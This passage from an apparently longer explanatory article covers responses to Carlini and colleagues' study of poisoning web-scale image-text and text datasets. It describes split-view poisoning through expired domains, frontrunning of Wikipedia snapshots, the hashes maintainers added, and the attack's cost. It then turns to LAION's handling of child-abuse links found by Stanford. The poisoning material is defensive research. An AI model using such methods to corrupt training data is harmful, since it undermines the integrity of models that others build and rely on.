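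None of these defences suits Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that has no editors and no trusted original. For such collections, Carlini and colleagues suggest accepting a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control many of them. This rule would also discard anything that only one honest website had published. The team leaves the details to future work.

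### Public logs of dataset contents

All these defences assume that the maintainer is honest and that nobody has tampered with the index. Someone who broke into a maintainer's account could replace the hashes along with the addresses, or give one user a different list from everyone else. Carlini and colleagues therefore propose public logs of dataset contents, modelled on certificate transparency. In that system, issuers of website security certificates record them in public logs, where a website's owner can spot a certificate they never requested.

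A dataset log would record every address, caption and hash that a maintainer publishes. Users could confirm that they had all received the same list, and outsiders could look for wrong captions and expired addresses. Wikimedia could do the same for its snapshots. The team also suggests a similar log for download tools, so that a developer could not secretly give some users a malicious version.

A permanent log might conflict with privacy law. LAION removes an entry when someone in the EU makes a valid request about their personal data, but a log that nobody can alter would keep the address. The maintainer could perhaps log a hash of each line instead, but then outsiders could no longer search the log for bad captions. A log also cannot show that a picture was genuine when the maintainer hashed it. It would still record when each hash was published, so users could see how long an address had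 gone without one.

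## What the maintainers did, and a later disclosure to LAION that went differently

Carlini and colleagues report that after their warning, maintainers added cryptographic hashes of the images to six of the ten datasets. Four of the six belong to LAION and two to Google, where several of the authors worked.

| Dataset | Hashes before the warning | Change the authors report |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | Of address and caption only | Image hashes added |
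| LAION-2B-multi | Of address and caption only | Image hashes added |
| LAION-1B-nolang | Of address and caption only | Image hashes added |
| LAION-400M | None | Image hashes added, use optional |
| Conceptual 12M | None | Image hashes added |
| CC-3M | None | Image hashes added |
| COYO-700M | Perceptual hashes of images | None |
| VGG Face | None | None |
| FaceScrub | Cryptographic hashes of images | None |
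| PubFig | Cryptographic hashes of images, from version 1.2 | None |

The first three datasets together make up LAION-5B. LAION already offered a version of it with a hash on each line, but had computed the hash from the text of the address and caption. Checking the hash would reveal a change to the index but not a new picture at an old address, because the address and caption would stay the same.

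FaceScrub and PubFig already had the right kind of hash. They mainly needed download scripts that checked it, because most scripts did not. The team shared its advice with makers of download tools, but img2dataset is the only tool it reports was changed.

There is little evidence of what the maintainers of COYO-700M and VGG Face did after February 2023. Carlini and colleagues do not list either dataset among those that adopted SHA-256 hashes, but they did not update that list between the 2023 and 2024 versions of their paper.

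Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the frontrunning flaw before the paper came out, but neither the 2023 nor the 2024 version mentions any change to the snapshots. In the 2024 version, Carlini and colleagues still describe copying articles in numerical order as Wikipedia's "current" method. This suggests that Wikimedia had not yet fixed the flaw, although Carlini and colleagues may have kept the 2023 wording without checking again.

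### When LAION added its hashes

In the 2023 version of their paper, Carlini et al. wrote that the six datasets "now release their dataset with SHA-256 hashes". The common account that maintainers fixed the flaw before the paper went online on 20 February is based on this claim. But LAION's August 2024 statement dates the LAION-5B hashes to March 2023, following the study. If LAION's date is right, Carlini et al. announced its fix nine to 39 days before it existed.

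LAION's wording is ambiguous, however. "Back in March 2023" ends a sentence that mentions both the hashes and the study, so it might date either. Elsewhere in the same statement, LAION dates the hashes to "early 2023", which could mean January or February. "Following the study" might also mean after the private warning rather than after publication, in which case both accounts of the timing could be true.

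They would still disagree about the kind of hash. LAION mentions MD5 and SHA-1 but not SHA-256, and some outside evidence supports the mention of MD5. David Thiel, chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studies the harmful use of technology, began examining LAION-5B in September 2023. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that its metadata contained "exact fingerprints" of the images. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* mentions MD5 matches among his results. So by the end of 2023 LAION-5B had image hashes that an outsider could use, and at least some were probably MD5. LAION may also have released SHA-256 hashes without mentioning them.

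The conflict concerns only the three parts of LAION-5B. LAION does not date the hashes for LAION-400M, and nothing contradicts the authors' account of Google's two datasets. All the maintainers received a warning before publication, but the six datasets may not all have had their fix by then. The timing made little difference to most users, because img2dataset checks hashes only if they turn the option on.

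The 2024 version of the paper repeats the sentence about the six datasets word for word. By then the sentence was out of date for another reason: LAION had withdrawn its datasets in December 2023, after Thiel found links to illegal images in LAION-5B. LAION did not release a corrected version until August 2024.

### Later datasets and the reviewers' objection

LAION made the hashes for LAION-400M optional because, as Carlini et al. put it, "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one". Leaving that choice to users is reasonable, since checking hashes would cut CC-3M to a third of its size.

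Data loss is a poorer excuse for publishing no hashes at all, since users are free to ignore them. Yet three large datasets that appeared after the paper went online had none. Carlini and colleagues added them to their table in 2024:

- MMC4-FF: 375 million entries, with 0.14% on expired domains.
- OBELISC: 353 million entries, with 0.09% on expired domains.
- Falcon RefinedWeb: 276 million entries, with 0.24% on expired domains.

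These shares are lower than for any of the original ten datasets, as expected for newer ones. But $1,000 would still have bought control of at least 0.01% of each, or roughly 35,000 entries, far more than the 1,000 per target in the team's experiment.

Ignorance of the flaw probably doesn't explain all three cases. Ludwig Schmidt, one of the five curators whom Carlini and colleagues thank, also co-wrote the MMC4 paper. Carlini and colleagues don't date their discussions with him, so he may have learned of the advice too late to act on it. To follow the advice, a maker who never downloads the images would also have to fetch and hash hundreds of millions of files.

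The lack of hashes led to a dispute with the conference that published the paper. The IEEE symposium's reviewers accepted it for its measurements and for showing that poisoning is practical, but they printed two reservations alongside it. They expected an attack paper to break an existing defence or expose a weakness researchers had overlooked, and they thought this one did neither, because the attack works only where "standard integrity protection measures are absent". They also wanted more discussion of how to defend against poisoning at scale, for example by telling trustworthy edits from untrustworthy ones.

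In their printed reply, the authors accepted that the attack works only when a dataset lacks protection, but said that this is true of "every large scale dataset ever released in the last decade". They compared it to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the website runs them. Programmers have a reliable defence against that too, but some don't use it, so some websites remain vulnerable.

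The authors have the stronger argument, although they overstate it. FaceScrub was released with hashes in 2014, but at 100,000 images it is hardly large. The comparison with SQL injection also favours dataset maintainers' critics too much, since a website gives up almost nothing by defending against it, while a dataset can lose most of its images when hashes are checked. The authors raise this loss in the same reply, and it is their best answer, because a protection with such a large drawback was never really standard. The reviewers' first objection also applies only to split-view poisoning, since hashes do not prevent frontrunning.

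### The Stanford report of December 2023

LAION received a different kind of disclosure ten months after the poisoning paper. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported that LAION-5B contained links to images of child sexual abuse. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) put the total at 3,226 suspected cases, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008.

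LAION took its datasets offline on 19 December, the day before Stanford published its report. LAION later complained that it had heard of the report only a day before publication, from Bloomberg, although Stanford had known of the problem for "many weeks or even months". It argued that the affected organisation should hear first, as in coordinated disclosure.

Press reports broadly support LAION's account of the timing. 404 Media had the study before publication. According to Gizmodo's *An Influential AI Dataset Contains Thousands of Suspected Child Sexual Abuse Images*, LAION acted after receiving an embargoed copy, which it had to keep private until a set time. Gizmodo does not say who sent the copy.

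According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, the researchers reported the image addresses to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which receives such reports in the United States, and to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P). Stanford does not mention telling LAION, either there or in Thiel's interview with Hendrix.

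Thiel's team had good legal reasons to go to child protection bodies first. In the United States it is a crime to search for, view or possess such images, even for research, and Thiel told Hendrix that anyone who came across them in the dataset would have had a duty to report them. His team therefore could not confirm its findings by viewing the images. It sent image addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares pictures with known abuse images by perceptual hash, and passed the matches to C3P, whose staff can lawfully examine them. A list of working links is also dangerous, and Thiel was unsure whether publishing one would be legal.

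None of this required Stanford to tell journalists before LAION. It could have told LAION that the index contained confirmed abuse material, without supplying any links, and asked it to withdraw the dataset. LAION withdrew it within a day of hearing the news, so an earlier warning would probably have taken the links out of circulation sooner, though how much sooner is hard to judge. Thiel's team started work in September, but its first sample produced no matches, and confirming later matches took time.

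### An earlier report on Hugging Face

Stanford may have doubted that a private report would get results. 404 Media reported that Thiel pursued the subject after a tip from Alex Champandard, an AI researcher who had found an entry in LAION-2B-multi whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. Thiel told Hendrix that the outside party who approached Stanford had been unable to get anyone to act.

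Champandard complained in *Legal Issue*, a post on Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset. He claimed that another user had reported the same entry there in August 2022, and that LAION removed it seven months later, only after he drew attention to it. By then he had contacted Hugging Face, the FBI, Interpol and a non-profit funded by the US Department of Justice. He blamed Hugging Face at least as much as LAION.

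404 Media reported that one of LAION-5B's engineers had answered the original report in March 2023, saying that the link was dead but that they had removed it anyway because of the caption. Nobody could use the dead link to check what the image had shown. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, responded to the criticism by saying that people had spent a lot of time looking for abuse images in the dataset and had found none. But Champandard also estimated that the dataset contained between 1,000 and 20,000 abuse images, and Stanford's 1,008 confirmed cases fall just inside that range.

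LAION knew of the general risk by 2021, when its lead engineer, Richard Vencu, told a researcher in a public chat that LAION had tried to remove such links but that "there's no guarantee all of them are out". His comment makes it less likely that the Stanford findings came as a complete surprise, but it doesn't weaken LAION's complaint about the notice it received.

The researchers in the two cases also wanted LAION to do different things. Carlini and his co-authors offered a fix that LAION could add while leaving its datasets online. Thiel at first hoped to remove the illegal links but concluded that sites "should no longer host those datasets for download". Private notice is less useful if no simple repair would work, as he had come to think.

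His main difficulty was that deleting the links to abuse images could make them easier to find, a risk that adding hashes to an index doesn't create. Hugging Face keeps the old versions of a dataset, so if LAION deleted a few thousand lines, anyone could compare the versions and obtain a list of the links.

### A second use for the hashes

LAION spent eight months on a corrected dataset, Re-LAION-5B, and the hashes it had made after the poisoning study were essential. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that works to remove abuse images from the internet, and C3P both keep hashes of images they have already identified. LAION had a hash for each picture in its index, so it could compare the two sets and delete every matching entry without opening an image or visiting a link, and without the child protection bodies handing over any pictures.

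LAION found 18 matches with the 2.2 million hashes IWF supplied and 1,129 with the 14 million from C3P. It found another 1,714 with a list of 3,114 hashes from Thiel, who worked with LAION after the report came out. These matches total 2,861, but LAION removed 2,236 links, presumably because some appeared on more than one list. The IWF and C3P lists can account for at most 1,147 of the removals, or about half, so Stanford's work remained important even with these much larger lists available.

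The hashes LAION had saved in 2023 also let it identify pictures that had since disappeared from the web. PhotoDNA could examine an image only while its address still worked, and about 30% of the addresses that Thiel's team checked were dead. LAION thinks about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were probably dead. Finding them is still useful because someone who downloaded the dataset earlier may still have the pictures.

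LAION was fortunate to have used MD5 hashes, as the lists from IWF and C3P did. If it had computed only SHA-256 hashes, as Carlini and colleagues advised, it would have had to download the pictures again, including illegal ones, to use those lists.

Exact hashes are less suited to this task than to preventing poisoning, because they miss every resized or recompressed copy of a known image. LAION is therefore too confident in calling 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the links to material known to its partners. Thiel guessed, from what he called a "gut feeling", that the true number might be two to five times what he had found.

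LAION also had to avoid revealing which links had matched. It hid them among a much larger group of deletions, using automatic filters to remove about 65 million entries from one version of Re-LAION-5B and 176 million from a stricter one. Even in the smaller group, only about one entry in 29,000 is a matched link. LAION asked people who still held the old dataset to compare it with the new index and delete every entry that was not in the new one. They could do this without downloading the images again or learning which entries had matched.

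Human Rights Watch made a simpler disclosure in May 2024, when it gave LAION 399 links to pictures that might reveal private information about children. The pictures were not illegal, so Human Rights Watch could send the links directly and LAION could inspect them. LAION confirmed the problem for only some of the links, but removed every entry that matched the list.
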